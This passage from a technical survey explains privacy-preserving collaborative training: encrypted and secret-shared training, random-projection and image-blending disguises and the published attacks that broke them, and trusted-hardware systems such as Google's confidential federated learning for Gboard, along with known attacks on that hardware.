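Training larger models can be feasible if the data owner helps throughout. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Remote machines do most of the computation that involves the model's fixed weights, and they do it on encrypted data. The data owner directs the training from a machine that needs no expensive graphics card.

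All of these systems have a single key owner, which suits one hospital renting computing power better than it suits a group of hospitals that don't trust one another. If 50 hospitals encrypted their records under one hospital's key, that hospital and the coordinator could together read every record.

### Training with a split key

Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues (2020), in *POSEIDON*, combined encrypted training with a key split among all the participants. The raw data stay in readable form on the participants' own machines, but the model is encrypted from start to finish:

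1. The participants create their key shares and a joint public key.
2. One of them encrypts the starting weights and sends them to the others.
3. Each participant runs the training calculation on its own data with the encrypted weights, which produces an encrypted gradient.
4. The participants add up the encrypted gradients, and the first one updates the encrypted weights.

Neither the coordinator nor the participants see a gradient, a sum or a model. The data stay protected even if all but one of the participants collude, provided they follow the protocol.

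Every refresh of a ciphertext now needs everyone's key share. This takes one round of messages, with traffic proportional to the number of participants. Sav and colleagues' formula gives 27 levels for one forward and backward pass through a three-layer network with cubic activation functions, if every multiplication uses one level. With the six levels they allowed per ciphertext, each pass needs at least five refreshes. The method therefore suits hospitals with reliable connections much better than phones.

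With 10 participants on a fast network, training a small three-layer classifier on handwritten digits took about an hour and a half. The classifier's accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 87.8% on average for participants training alone and 92.1% for ordinary training on the pooled data. Collaboration therefore improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points over training alone, but the restrictions left it about 2 points below ordinary training. For a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, Sav and colleagues estimated that training would take 1,404 hours, or 58 days, with 50 participants.

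### Dividing the data between servers

Multiparty computation can avoid most of the overhead of homomorphic encryption by relying on several servers that do not collude. Each participant splits its data into random shares. For example, a participant working modulo 100 could split 5 into 62 for server A and 43 for server B. Neither share reveals anything on its own, but they add up to 105, which is 5 modulo 100.

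The servers can add numbers by adding their shares, without communicating. To multiply, they have to exchange messages. One common method uses two random numbers, u and v, and their product, all split between the servers beforehand. If u is 3 and v is 4, the servers can multiply 5 by 7 as follows:

1. They reveal the differences 5 − 3 = 2 and 7 − 4 = 3 to each other. This gives nothing away, because neither server knows u or v.
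2. They use the identity 5 × 7 = uv + 2v + 3u + 2 × 3, which here is 12 + 8 + 9 + 6 = 35. Each server computes its share of the answer from its shares of u, v and uv.

Neural networks need many multiplications, so training speed depends heavily on the connection between the servers. In *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026), three servers trained a cell classifier for 20 passes in about 20 minutes over a connection of 5 gigabits per second, and in 45 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. The medical institutions could go offline after supplying their shares.

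Sav and colleagues compared POSEIDON with three server-based systems on a digit classifier, using 15 passes over the data:

| System | Who computes | How many may collude | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSEIDON | 3 participants | 2 | 73.1 hours | 92.5–96.2% |
| SecureML | 2 servers | None | 81.7 hours | 93.1–93.4% |
| SecureNN | 3 servers | None | 1.03 hours | 93.4% |
| FALCON | 3 servers | None | 0.56 hours | 97.4% |

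The settings are hard to compare fairly, but the more than hundredfold difference between POSEIDON and FALCON gives a good idea of how much time participants can save by trusting outside servers.

That trust is hard to check. In a two-server system, the servers can collude by adding their shares to read the raw training data without the participants noticing. In three-server systems that rely on an honest majority, two dishonest servers can break the protection. Collusion is less likely when independent organisations run the servers, but Sav and colleagues point out that these organisations gain nothing from the model, so it is mainly the risk to their reputation that keeps them honest.

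Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Training in IoT Aggregation Scenarios*, avoid helper servers by having the coordinator work directly with the data owners. They use one encryption scheme for addition and another for multiplication. Their method withstands a coordinator that colludes with all but two of the data owners. However, it covers only logistic regression, support vector machines and naive Bayes, which are much simpler than neural networks.

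Another way to save time is to let the coordinator see some intermediate results. *PrivColl* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) does this for organisations that hold different information about the same people, such as one hospital with heart readings and another with blood tests. Each organisation multiplies its data by its own part of the model, and the system uses secret sharing only to add up the results. The coordinator sees each total, so the servers avoid slow multiplications. According to the paper's proof, however, an attacker could also learn the dot product of every pair of training examples, which measures how similar two people's records are. Like secure aggregation, the system needs at least two honest organisations.

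### What encryption leaves open

Once decrypted, a model trained under encryption can reveal as much about its training data as any other model. Mihara states that the method does not protect against inference from the decrypted model. POSEIDON can keep the model encrypted even after training. A user submits an encrypted input, and the participants re-encrypt the prediction so that only the user can read it. The predictions can still leak information about the training data, and Sav and colleagues do not guarantee protection against attacks that exploit this. Limiting that leakage requires differential privacy, which usually reduces accuracy.

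The key holders also need to know what they are decrypting. In the toy example, a malicious coordinator could submit participant 1's ciphertext, (12, 585), and claim that it was the sum. The three participants would return 24, 48 and 12, and the coordinator would subtract their total from 585 to get 501, which reveals the 5. If the participants were training a model on raw data, the coordinator could submit a patient's encrypted record in place of the finished model. The participants would see only the ciphertext and their own partial results, and encryption alone does not prove that the coordinator did the agreed calculation, so they would need a separate proof.

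## Can participants disguise their data before sending it?

A small sensor may be unable to train a model or run heavy encryption, but it can disguise its readings by multiplying them by a secret random matrix before uploading them, a method called random projection. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2019) combined random projection with deep learning in *On Lightweight Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning for Internet-of-Things Objects*, and the same four researchers tested it more widely the following year. The method needs little computation and resists collusion, but nobody has proved that it hides the data, and researchers have broken several related methods.

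### Multiplying by a secret matrix

Participant i creates a matrix Rᵢ with k rows and d columns, where d is the number of readings in a recording. It draws every entry at random from a normal distribution, keeps the matrix secret and uses it for all its recordings. For a recording x with label y, it sends

(Rᵢ·x, y)

If k is smaller than d, the disguised recording is also shorter than the original, which saves bandwidth.

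A participant with the recording (0.2, 0.5) and a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1) sends 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.2 and −1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.3. Anyone who has the matrix can solve these two equations for the readings. The coordinator has only 1.2 and 0.3, and some matrix would produce those values from any recording except (0, 0).

The coordinator can still train on such numbers, because a network can learn to compensate for the matrix. Suppose the sum of the two readings, here 0.7, helps distinguish walking from sitting. The coordinator can get 0.7 from the disguised numbers by giving them weights of 2/3 and −1/3, since 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. In general, if a matrix Ψ extracts useful features from x, then Ψ·R⁻¹ extracts the same features from R·x. Training can find suitable weights from the labelled examples. Participants later disguise new recordings with the same matrix before the model classifies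 them.

### Why everyone needs a different matrix

If all the participants disguised their data with the same matrix, a single colluder could give it to the coordinator and expose everyone. Jiang and colleagues point out this flaw in a 2018 scheme by Shen and colleagues. If each participant uses a private matrix, colluders can reveal only their own, which reveal nothing about anyone else's. A participant is therefore as safe when all the others collude as when none do, and the coordinator gains nothing by adding fake participants. Secure aggregation and distributed noise cannot provide this protection against collusion. The coordinator also sends out no model during training, so it has no parameters to tamper with.

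However, private matrices make the learning harder. Suppose a second wearer's matrix has the rows (0, 1) and (2, −1). The recording (0.2, 0.5) then becomes (0.5, −0.1), and the weights that recover the sum of 0.7 are 1.5 and 0.5. A single network has to work for both wearers without any information about who sent which recording. With N participants, every class appears in N different forms.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two readings per example and two well-separated classes. A small neural network and a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, were both 99% accurate on undisguised data. Both did worse on disguised data as more participants joined. The network's lead grew from 2 percentage points with 4 participants to 7 with 20, which supports the choice of deep learning.

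They then tried four real tasks, with these accuracies:

| Task | No disguise | Fewer participants | More participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.7% | 96.9% with 40 | 86.2% with 400 |
| Spam detection | 96.5% | 96% with 1 | 83.3% with 200 |
| Spoken digits | 98.2% | 95.3% with 10 | 86.2% with 50 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 95% | 80.6% with 1 | Lower still |

The total amount of data stayed the same, so each participant had less as the group grew. With 400 participants, each had only 150 training digits. Some of the lost accuracy may come from having so few examples disguised with each matrix. Pooling the disguised data still gave higher average accuracy than having the coordinator train a separate network for each participant, by about five points for spam.

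Accuracy on the photographs fell by more than 14 points even with one participant, and therefore only one matrix. Image networks rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which random projection scrambles, so this loss may be hard to avoid. None of the tasks used body signals, so it is unclear how well the method would work for the activity classifier.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues added random noise directly to the raw data to give differential privacy. At an ε of 100, which is almost no protection, accuracy was 86.6% on handwritten digits and 75.9% on photographs. At an ε of 10, it was 11.4% and 59.8%, and people could still make out what the noisy images showed, whereas they could make out nothing in the projected ones. Adding noise to raw images is therefore a poor way to disguise their appearance, but this does not make projection more private overall, because projection guarantees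 no value of ε. Federated learning also adds its noise to updates rather than raw data, which can reduce accuracy much less.

### Fourteen Raspberry Pis

To measure the burden on weak hardware, Jiang and colleagues used 14 Raspberry Pi 2 boards, which are small, cheap computers. Each held 4,285 handwritten digits for training. Projecting them took 0.96 seconds, and each board uploaded 33.6 megabytes. Crowd-ML, an early form of federated learning, took 367 seconds per board and exchanged 3.5 times as much data. It was also less accurate, at 91.3% compared with 95.6%, because it trained only a simple linear classifier. Training a deep network on the boards would have taken even longer. However, projection required 928 seconds of computing by the coordinator, compared with about one second for Crowd-ML.

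The difference from encryption is larger, but the comparison is less direct. A board took 116 hours to encrypt 714 test images for CryptoNets, or about ten minutes per image, and 0.16 seconds to project them all. Projection was therefore about 2.6 million times faster, but this figure applies to hiding images for prediction, not to encrypted training.

### When the coordinator knows some of the originals

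The scheme assumes that the coordinator never obtains an original recording together with its disguised version. Suppose it learns that (0.2, 0.5) became (1.2, 0.3) and that (0.8, 0.1) became (1.0, −0.7). If the first row of the matrix is (a, b), then

0.2a + 0.5b = 1.2
0.8a + 0.1b = 1.0

and the only solution is a = 1, b = 2. The second row follows in the same way. For recordings with d readings, d such pairs are enough to find the whole matrix, provided that none of the recordings is a combination of the others. This is a known input-output attack.

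An earlier scheme, which Liu and colleagues published in 2012, gave the coordinator a way to carry out the attack. It used classifiers that depend on the distances between examples, and private matrices make distances between different people's data meaningless. To correct for this, the coordinator sent everyone the same public examples and the participants returned them in disguise. Jiang and colleagues point out that a coordinator could choose those examples to extract a participant's matrix. For example, it could send (1, 0) and (0, 1) and get back the matrix's two columns, (1, −1) and (2, 1). Jiang and colleagues' own scheme does not need this exchange, because a deep network does not have to be given the distances.

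The coordinator could still obtain pairs in other ways. A wearer might have uploaded the same run to a fitness website, or the coordinator might have collected raw recordings before adopting the scheme. Anonymous uploads would make the pairs harder to match, but Jiang and colleagues leave anonymity optional because it may be too demanding for small devices.

If the matrix itself leaks and k equals d, the coordinator can almost always recover every recording exactly. For smaller k, Jiang and colleagues measure the remaining protection by the variance of the coordinator's estimate of reading xⱼ:

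(2/k)·xⱼ² + (1/k)·(sum of the squares of all the other readings)

This formula overstates the coordinator's error when k is close to d. For a recording of 100 readings projected to 99 numbers, it gives errors about as large as the readings themselves. But the coordinator has 99 equations for 100 unknowns, and the squared error of the smallest solution averages only 1% of the recording's total squared size. The formula fits a cruder estimate, in which the coordinator multiplies the disguised numbers by the transposed matrix instead of solving the equations. Jiang and colleagues' claim that projection beats noise even after a leak relies on this formula with k = d − 1.

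An attacker who has the matrix can also use outside data. *Difficulty in estimating visual information from randomly sampled images* (2020) describes an attacker who projects similar images with the known matrix, then fits a second matrix to reverse the projection as well as possible. Only heavy compression would leave much protection after the matrix leaks, and compression reduces accuracy. With 100 participants, keeping 43% of the data lowered accuracy on digits from 95.5% to 92.9%.

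### Statistical attacks

Even without any matching pairs, a coordinator can estimate how far apart two recordings are if they share a matrix, because random projection roughly preserves distances. It also roughly preserves each recording's overall size, apart from a known scaling factor. If a disguised recording contains 100 numbers, the coordinator's estimate of the size is typically within about 7%. Unless the sensor rescales its readings first, the coordinator could tell that a wearer hardly moved all day, even though the recording stays unreadable.

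Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009), in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs*, attacked matrices that preserve distances exactly, as a rotation does. Their attacker knows a few original records but not which disguised records they correspond to:

1. The attacker matches the known records to disguised ones by comparing their lengths and the distances between them.
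2. It considers all the rotations and reflections consistent with those matches, and calculates how likely a random choice among them is to give a good estimate of each remaining record.
3. It picks the most exposed record and estimates it.

On a real dataset with 16 values per record, knowing four records made it possible to estimate another to within 7% with a probability above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' matrices preserve distances only approximately, so the matching would be less reliable against their scheme.

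Another attack uses independent component analysis, which can separate mixed signals, such as the voices of several people talking at once, by looking for combinations that are statistically independent. Giannella and colleagues explain that an earlier study argued this would usually fail against random projection, because real measurements are rarely independent and the method cannot recover their order or scale. *Practical Lossless Federated Singular Vector Decomposition over Billion-Scale Data* (2021) tested the attack on data disguised with block-shaped matrices. It recovered less as the blocks grew, and nothing useful at a block size of 1,000.

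Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt*, attacked a linear disguise for chest X-rays, with more worrying results. Their attacker had both the original and disguised images but did not know which matched. It adjusted its own encoder until the outputs had the same overall distribution as the disguised images. The encoder's error was 0.43 times that of guessing the average disguised image. The attacker then trained a classifier on the encoder's outputs to detect edema, a build-up of fluid. On the real disguised images, the classifier scored 0.86 on a ranking measure where guessing gives 0.5.

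The attack is well suited to targeting a hospital that disguises thousands of images with one secret. It would be harder to use against people with wearable devices who each have their own matrix and few recordings, especially if the coordinator cannot tell which recordings come from the same person.

### Blending images: InstaHide

*InstaHide* (2020) disguises images by blending two private images with several public ones, using random weights that add up to 1. The participant then flips the sign of each pixel at random. For instance, if the private pixels are 0.6 and −0.2, the public ones are 0.4 and 0.1, and the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the blend is 0.27, which may become −0.27. The participant also blends the labels with the same weights. Training on the disguised images reduced accuracy only slightly. The designers, Huang, Song, Li and Arora, tried to break the method without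 success and released a set of disguised images as a public challenge. InstaHide won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved the challenge within months. It contained 5,000 disguised images made from 100 private ones, so each private image appeared in about 100 blends. The attack had three stages:

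1. They dropped the signs, turning both 0.27 and −0.27 into 0.27, so the random flips no longer concealed which images were related.
2. They trained a neural network to judge whether two blends shared a private image. It was right 91% of the time, which was enough to sort the blends into 100 groups.
3. They read the weights from the blended labels and searched for the 100 images that best explained all the blends. The public images acted as random noise, which largely averaged out.

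The computation took under an hour and produced nearly identical copies of all 100 images. Blending in more images did not help, even with more than 100 per blend. Releasing only one blend per private image did not reliably help either, because an attacker with the full public collection could identify and subtract the public images in a blend, which usually left a nearly perfect copy of the private image.

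### A secret network: NeuraCrypt

InstaHide and random projection both rely mainly on linear operations. NeuraCrypt, which Yala and colleagues designed for hospitals, instead uses a secret neural network with random weights. It cuts each X-ray into small patches, passes them through several layers of this network, adds a secret code for each patch's position and shuffles the patches. The hospital then publishes the encoded patches with the diagnosis for each X-ray.

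When two hospitals disguised their data with separate secret networks, a model trained on the combined data averaged 0.82 on the ranking measure, the same as a model trained on the original images. The method also resisted the distribution-matching attack that had worked on the linear disguise. Yala and colleagues proved that an ideal version would be private but stressed that the proof did not cover the network they had built. They too published a challenge.

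Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, solved one part of it, matching 14,643 original X-rays to their disguised versions. They first compared simple statistics, such as a patch's mean, that carried over into the disguised form, but only about 2% of the resulting matches were correct. They then used the position codes to undo the shuffling, which raised this to about 50%. That was enough to train a copy of the secret network, which they used to match every image. The attack took less than six hours on one machine.

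Yala and colleagues replied that this part of the challenge was only an intermediate step, since an attacker who already had all the originals would have no need to attack the disguised data. They noted that the other part, in which the attacker has only similar X-rays, remained unsolved. Carlini and colleagues agreed that they could not break NeuraCrypt without some originals, but argued that an attacker could easily get a few, for example by having a scan at the hospital and requesting a copy. They calculated that about 60 matched pairs contain enough information to determine the secret network.

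The objection about realism is fair for the attack as carried out, but 60 pairs is a small number for a hospital with thousands of patients. Carlini and colleagues also point out that a hospital cannot take back data it has published, so a better attack ten years later would expose today's patients.

The NeuraCrypt group made more cautious claims in its later papers. In *Syfer*, Yala, Quach and colleagues (2022) combined random layers with trained ones. Their X-ray classifiers scored 0.78 on images disguised this way, compared with 0.86 on original images and 0.53 on images disguised with differentially private noise. In *PEOPL*, Esfahanizadeh, Yala and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that their encoding might offer no privacy if some of the hospital's images were also public, and they warned against using it for sensitive data in practice.

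### What theory says about disguised examples

These failures occur because a disguise has to preserve enough information for a model to learn from, and an attacker can train a model too. Carlini and colleagues proved theorems based on this observation. If the coordinator can use the disguised examples to train classifiers for many unrelated questions, it can run all of those classifiers on a single disguised example. Their combined answers will usually show which of two candidate originals the example came from, even if both have the same label.

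A disguise designed for a single task might avoid this problem by removing everything except the label, but whoever built it would already need to know how to classify the data, which would make the training unnecessary. Carlini and colleagues proved that anyone able to use such a perfect disguise could extract a nearly perfect classifier from it with two labelled examples.

The 2020 theorems do not cover disguises that use secret keys such as Rᵢ. The 2021 paper extends the attacks to disguises with keys, if the attacker can get examples of its choice disguised with the same key. Liu and colleagues' public examples gave the coordinator this ability, but Jiang and colleagues' scheme does not.

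If participants send their disguised data only once, the coordinator can combine one participant's data with examples it has invented, train a model, and repeat this as often as it likes. Multiparty computation can prevent this reuse because it requires further messages from the participants. No protocol in which each participant sends only one message can give the same guarantee.

Most of these results concern telling examples apart, which is easier than reconstructing them. Carlini and colleagues state that their theorems do not rule out a disguise that only prevents reconstruction. Jiang and colleagues claim only that random projection prevents reconstruction, because reconstruction appears to be hard without the projection matrix. InstaHide's designers had relied on a similar argument.

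## Can sealed hardware replace trust in the coordinator?

Adding noise centrally harms a model's accuracy least, but somebody has to see everyone's data and add the noise honestly. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor, is an attempt to have hardware do this instead of a person or company.

### What the processor can prove

Most of the systems below run on AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. Both seal off a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The software that manages the virtual machines, called the hypervisor, can ordinarily read all their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, explains how AMD prevents this. A small separate processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never reveals it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts the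 virtual machine's memory with this key and detects any attempt by the hypervisor to swap in old or altered contents.

Attestation then lets someone far away check what is running:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the small processor computes a short fingerprint of the software in it. Changing one character of the program would change the fingerprint.
2. It signs a report containing the fingerprint and, usually, a public key that the program has just created. The signing key comes from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
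3. The participant checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it trusts. If both match, it encrypts its data with the public key, so that only that program can decrypt them.

A matching fingerprint shows which program is running but not whether it is any good. Somebody still has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the same fingerprint. The operator can also switch the machine off at any time, so the hardware cannot guarantee that training finishes.

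Participants also have to trust AMD or Intel, and whoever physically holds the server. In a cloud data centre, the company that owns the server usually runs the hypervisor too. Asad and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP therefore treats the company's software as hostile but relies on the company not to tamper with the hardware.

### From the phone to a noisy result

Eichner and colleagues at Google built a general system on this basis, which they call confidential federated computations. Its central part is the ledger, a key service that itself runs in sealed hardware:

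1. The ledger creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in its sealed memory.
2. A phone downloads the public key, the ledger's attestation report and an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the data, in what order and how many times. In one example, a first program selects some of the records and a second adds them up with noise, at an ε of at most 1. Each may use the data once.
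3. The phone checks that the report comes from genuine hardware running an approved ledger, and that the ledger program and the policy both appear in a public log.
4. The phone encrypts its data and binds the policy to them, so that nobody can later substitute a more permissive one. It then uploads the result to ordinary storage.
5. When a program in another sealed machine wants the data, it sends the ledger its own attestation report. The ledger compares the report with the policy, records the use and unlocks the data for that program.
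6. The program encrypts anything it passes on to the next program. Only the last program in the policy may release a readable result, after adding noise.

An independent non-profit runs the log, and anyone can detect an attempt to change or delete past entries. Outsiders can therefore list every program that might process any phone's data, without examining the phones.

The log can expose a bad policy but cannot block it, so if Google signed and published a policy with far too little noise, phones would accept it until somebody noticed. The design allows phones to require a second signature from an independent auditor, but the production system did not use this option in March 2025. The phone's checks also run inside an app from the coordinator. Google has published the code for these checks, but Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that the apps containing it may be proprietary or hard to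 compare with their source code.

A company can keep part of its processing secret without weakening the privacy guarantee. The secret part must handle one person's data at a time and retain nothing between people. The public program then clips the result and adds noise, which limits each person's influence whatever the secret part did.

### Fakes, repeated queries and restarts

This arrangement protects against sybils. Even if the coordinator surrounds a participant with fakes that send zeros, the sealed program adds the full noise before releasing the sum. The phone can confirm this in advance, because the policy names the program. The noise reduces accuracy no more than it would with a trusted coordinator.

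An operator might try to weaken the protection by submitting one person's data many times. A hundred copies would have a hundred times the influence that the noise is meant to hide. Each authorisation from the ledger therefore contains a unique number, which stops the operator from reusing it to process the same data twice.

The operator can also repeat the whole query. If the program adds fresh noise each time, averaging 100 results makes the noise ten times smaller. If it reuses the same noise, the operator can cancel it by subtracting one result from another. Suppose the noise is 2 and the participants hold 5, 7 and 9. The operator gets 23 with everyone included and 18 without the first participant, and the difference is the first participant's value, 5. The ledger prevents both attacks by counting how often each program has used the data and refusing further runs once the count reaches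 the policy's limit.

The operator might then try to falsify the ledger's count by restoring it to an earlier state or running two copies side by side. The simplest version keeps the count and the private key in the same sealed memory, so a restart that erases the count also erases the key and makes the data unreadable. But an ordinary crash would then destroy everyone's uploads, so the full system keeps the records on several sealed machines that have to agree on every change.

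Long training runs also need to survive crashes. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that saves its progress after every round and releases a model after every tenth. If it crashes in round 206, it may resume from the progress saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier. Resuming from round 195 would release the round 200 model a second time with different noise, and the two versions together would reveal more about the training data than either does alone.

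Deadlines are harder to enforce than limits on how many times data can be used, because sealed machines have no trustworthy clock. An operator could keep data readable past the expiry dates on the ledger's keys by giving the ledger an old time, but the limits on use would still apply.

### Gboard moves its training to the server

In September 2026 Daly and colleagues reported that Google was using this approach to train language models for Gboard. Phones now encrypt and upload the training data itself instead of updates, and sealed machines do all the training. The access policy contains the full text of the training program. One sealed machine runs this program, checks the attestation reports of other sealed machines, and then divides the work among them.

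The new system reaches more people. During the 38 days the old system spent training a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received any work and 6.5 million could not finish the work they received. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, not including training time, and used all of them.

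More contributors also means that each one takes part less often. Both Japanese runs had 3,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions each, or 19.5 million in total. This is an average of 2.3 contributions per phone in the old system and 1.1 in the new one. Because all the data are available from the start, the program can also space out each phone's contributions as widely as possible. An English model shows how this affects the noise after 5,000 rounds:

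| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that any phone's data entered | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses of the same phone's data | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for the same privacy (zCDP of 0.232) | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) is the measure written earlier as ρ. It limits how much one phone's data can change the probabilities of everything released, and doubling the noise cuts ρ to a quarter.

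Google compared an English model from the new system with the one then in use, on 3.5 million phones each. The new model had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the old one after adjustment for the same noise method. People typed just as fast with the new model and changed Gboard's suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

With δ at one in a million, the standard conversion gives an ε of about 3.7 for the new model and 6.6 for the old one. Both are well above the value of about 1 required for meaningful protection against membership inference. The new model's 0.215 is also not especially low for Gboard. Daly and colleagues' 2024 review of federated learning reported values from 0.0144 to 1.86 for more than thirty earlier models.

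More importantly, people no longer have to take Google's word that its server adds the noise, because outsiders can read the program that adds it. In a sample policy, the program stops if the zCDP would exceed 0.58. Outsiders can verify such a limit, though perhaps not the lower zCDP that a particular run achieves.

The models are still small, with up to 10 million parameters. The 2024 review put the practical limit for training on phones at 10 to 20 million, so the new system has not yet produced the much larger models its designers hoped for. Larger models may need sealed graphics processors and faster communication between the sealed machines. Training also has to finish before the keys expire. If the keys last 30 days and collection takes six days, the program has 24 days to produce its results.

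### The data do leave the device

Google introduced federated learning as a way to train a model while "keeping all the training data on device". A widely used definition from 2019 also says that each participant's raw data are stored locally and not transferred. The new Gboard system does not meet that definition, but it does meet one that Daly and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their definition requires participants to control their data, which programs may use them and how those programs anonymise the results, but it does not specify where the computation happens.

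Attacks on updates and on secure aggregation show that the old promise offered less protection than it seemed to. In the new system, the operator can still supply the starting model, but the sealed program clips each contribution and adds full noise whatever that model contains. If the hardware works as intended, Gboard users are better protected from Google than before.

If the hardware fails, however, the consequences are worse. A coordinator that defeats the sealed hardware can read the training text directly, whereas one that defeated secure aggregation obtained an update and still had to reconstruct the text from it. The encrypted text also stays in storage for days or weeks, while the old system combined updates in memory as they arrived.

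Google could have kept the raw data on phones and still used sealed hardware. Eichner and colleagues also describe a version in which phones compute updates and upload them encrypted, with the same public policy and central noise. But phones would have to keep coming online during training, and their limited memory and computing power would restrict the model's size. Uploading the data once makes training simpler and allows the better scheduling that lowered the zCDP. Phone owners can opt out of the new system, as they could with the old one.

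### Hospitals that want to check one another

The model itself may also be a trade secret. Suppose a drug company wants to train its model on several hospitals' records without showing them the model or its training code. The hospitals can't inspect the code, so they can't rule out that it copies patient records. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) presents CITADEL++, a system built for this situation.

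Each hospital's data go to a separate sealed machine, where the company's secret code computes gradients. The code runs in a restricted area with no network connection, and the system starts it fresh each round so that it cannot accumulate information about patients. The gradients can leave only through a public program that clips them and adds a mask. Another sealed machine chooses the masks so that they add up to the required noise.

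For example, if three hospitals have the numbers 5, 7 and 9, the masks might be 40, −25 and −13, which add up to noise of 2. The machine that updates the model receives 45, −18 and −4, which add up to 23 instead of 21. If the second and third hospitals collude with the company, they can subtract their 7 and 9 from 23, but that leaves the first hospital's 5 plus all the noise. The full noise remains even if all but one of the hospitals collude with the company, whereas with ordinary distributed noise, they could also subtract their own shares of the noise. The noise hides one data item, so a patient with many separate records would have less protection.

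CITADEL++ was about as fast as ordinary federated learning with noise, and 7 to 543 times faster than the cryptographic system Pencil on ordinary processors. With batches of 64, isolating the secret code added 3.6% to the training time for a 12-layer language model but 44.3% for a tiny digit classifier. Chen and colleagues assume the hardware's guarantees hold, and they exclude side-channel and physical attacks.

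*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that an attacker can read everything in a participant's sealed memory. It therefore uses the hardware to prove that everyone trained correctly, not to keep data secret. Each hospital trains on its own data, and for every step the hardware signs a record with fingerprints of the input, the program and the output. An auditor then checks that the records are consistent with one another.

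Such records could reveal a coordinator that sends different models to different hospitals, because the fingerprint of the model each hospital received has to match the one the coordinator's program produced. The auditor can detect the deviation but not prevent it, so the hospitals would still need secure aggregation or noise to protect their updates.

ExclaveFL reduced training speed by less than 12%. Checking the records for 100 participants over 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds. The full design requires changes to AMD's firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, so the prototype imitates part of it in software on the main processor. This leaves some risk of the signing key leaking.

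### The hardware's record

Researchers have repeatedly broken sealed hardware. Recent attacks differ greatly in the access they require:

| Attack | Access needed | Hardware affected | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access to the server | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Physical access to the server | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel's older SGX with DDR4 memory | Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope |
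| Extraction of AMD's root secret | Full control of the server's software and firmware, but no physical access | AMD EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP | AMD acknowledged the first of two flaws and published a security notice |
| Side-channel studies | Usually control of the hypervisor | Several generations, including AMD SEV-SNP | AMD added protections against some of them to newer chips |

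Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, put the cost of equipment for physical attacks such as TEE.fail at under $1,000. TEE.fail exposed a key on which Intel's attestation depends. AMD has added a start-up check against a related attack called BadRAM, but Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, note that Battering RAM evades such checks.

Physical attacks are hard to rule out because attestation identifies the chip but not the building it is in. An operator could run a genuine chip in its own basement and produce a valid report. Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second proof, based on a security chip in the server, that the machine belongs to a known cloud provider. This would help hospitals whose service provider rents machines from a large cloud company, but it would not protect against a coordinator that owns the data centre.

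Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from which a chip derives its signing keys. AMD regularly fixes flaws in its firmware, and each new security version gets its own signing key so that participants can refuse reports from outdated versions. An attacker who breaks an old version should not be able to calculate the keys for newer ones, but an attacker with the root secret can calculate them all and forge a report for any version.

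A coordinator with the root secret of a single Milan chip could therefore present an unsealed program to phones as the approved ledger, and the phones would encrypt their data for that program. Requiring up-to-date firmware would not help, so the safest response is to reject all Milan chips. Daly and colleagues use AMD and Intel hardware for Gboard but do not specify which generations.

The same attack threatens ExclaveFL, which was designed to survive leaks from sealed memory but still relies on the chip's signing key remaining secret. Guo and colleagues excluded physical extraction of this key because of the cost and expertise it requires, but Shen and Qin needed no physical access. The ExclaveFL tests without graphics processors ran on Milan chips.

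Side channels are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as its timing or its pattern of memory use. Newer AMD chips can close one important channel by hiding encrypted memory from the hypervisor, although TEE.fail gets around this protection with physical access. Other channels could still reveal data, keys or the noise, and an operator who learned the noise could subtract it from the result. Programs can disguise their memory use, but the general methods slow them down considerably.

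### What Google's threat model leaves out

Eichner and colleagues exclude every kind of attack in the table from their threat model: physical attacks, side channels, and flaws in the processor or the software it hosts. They acknowledge that the system is not fully robust against a malicious data centre operator who can exploit such flaws. They excluded physical attacks partly because they judged that these require great sophistication, which is less convincing now that the equipment costs under $1,000.

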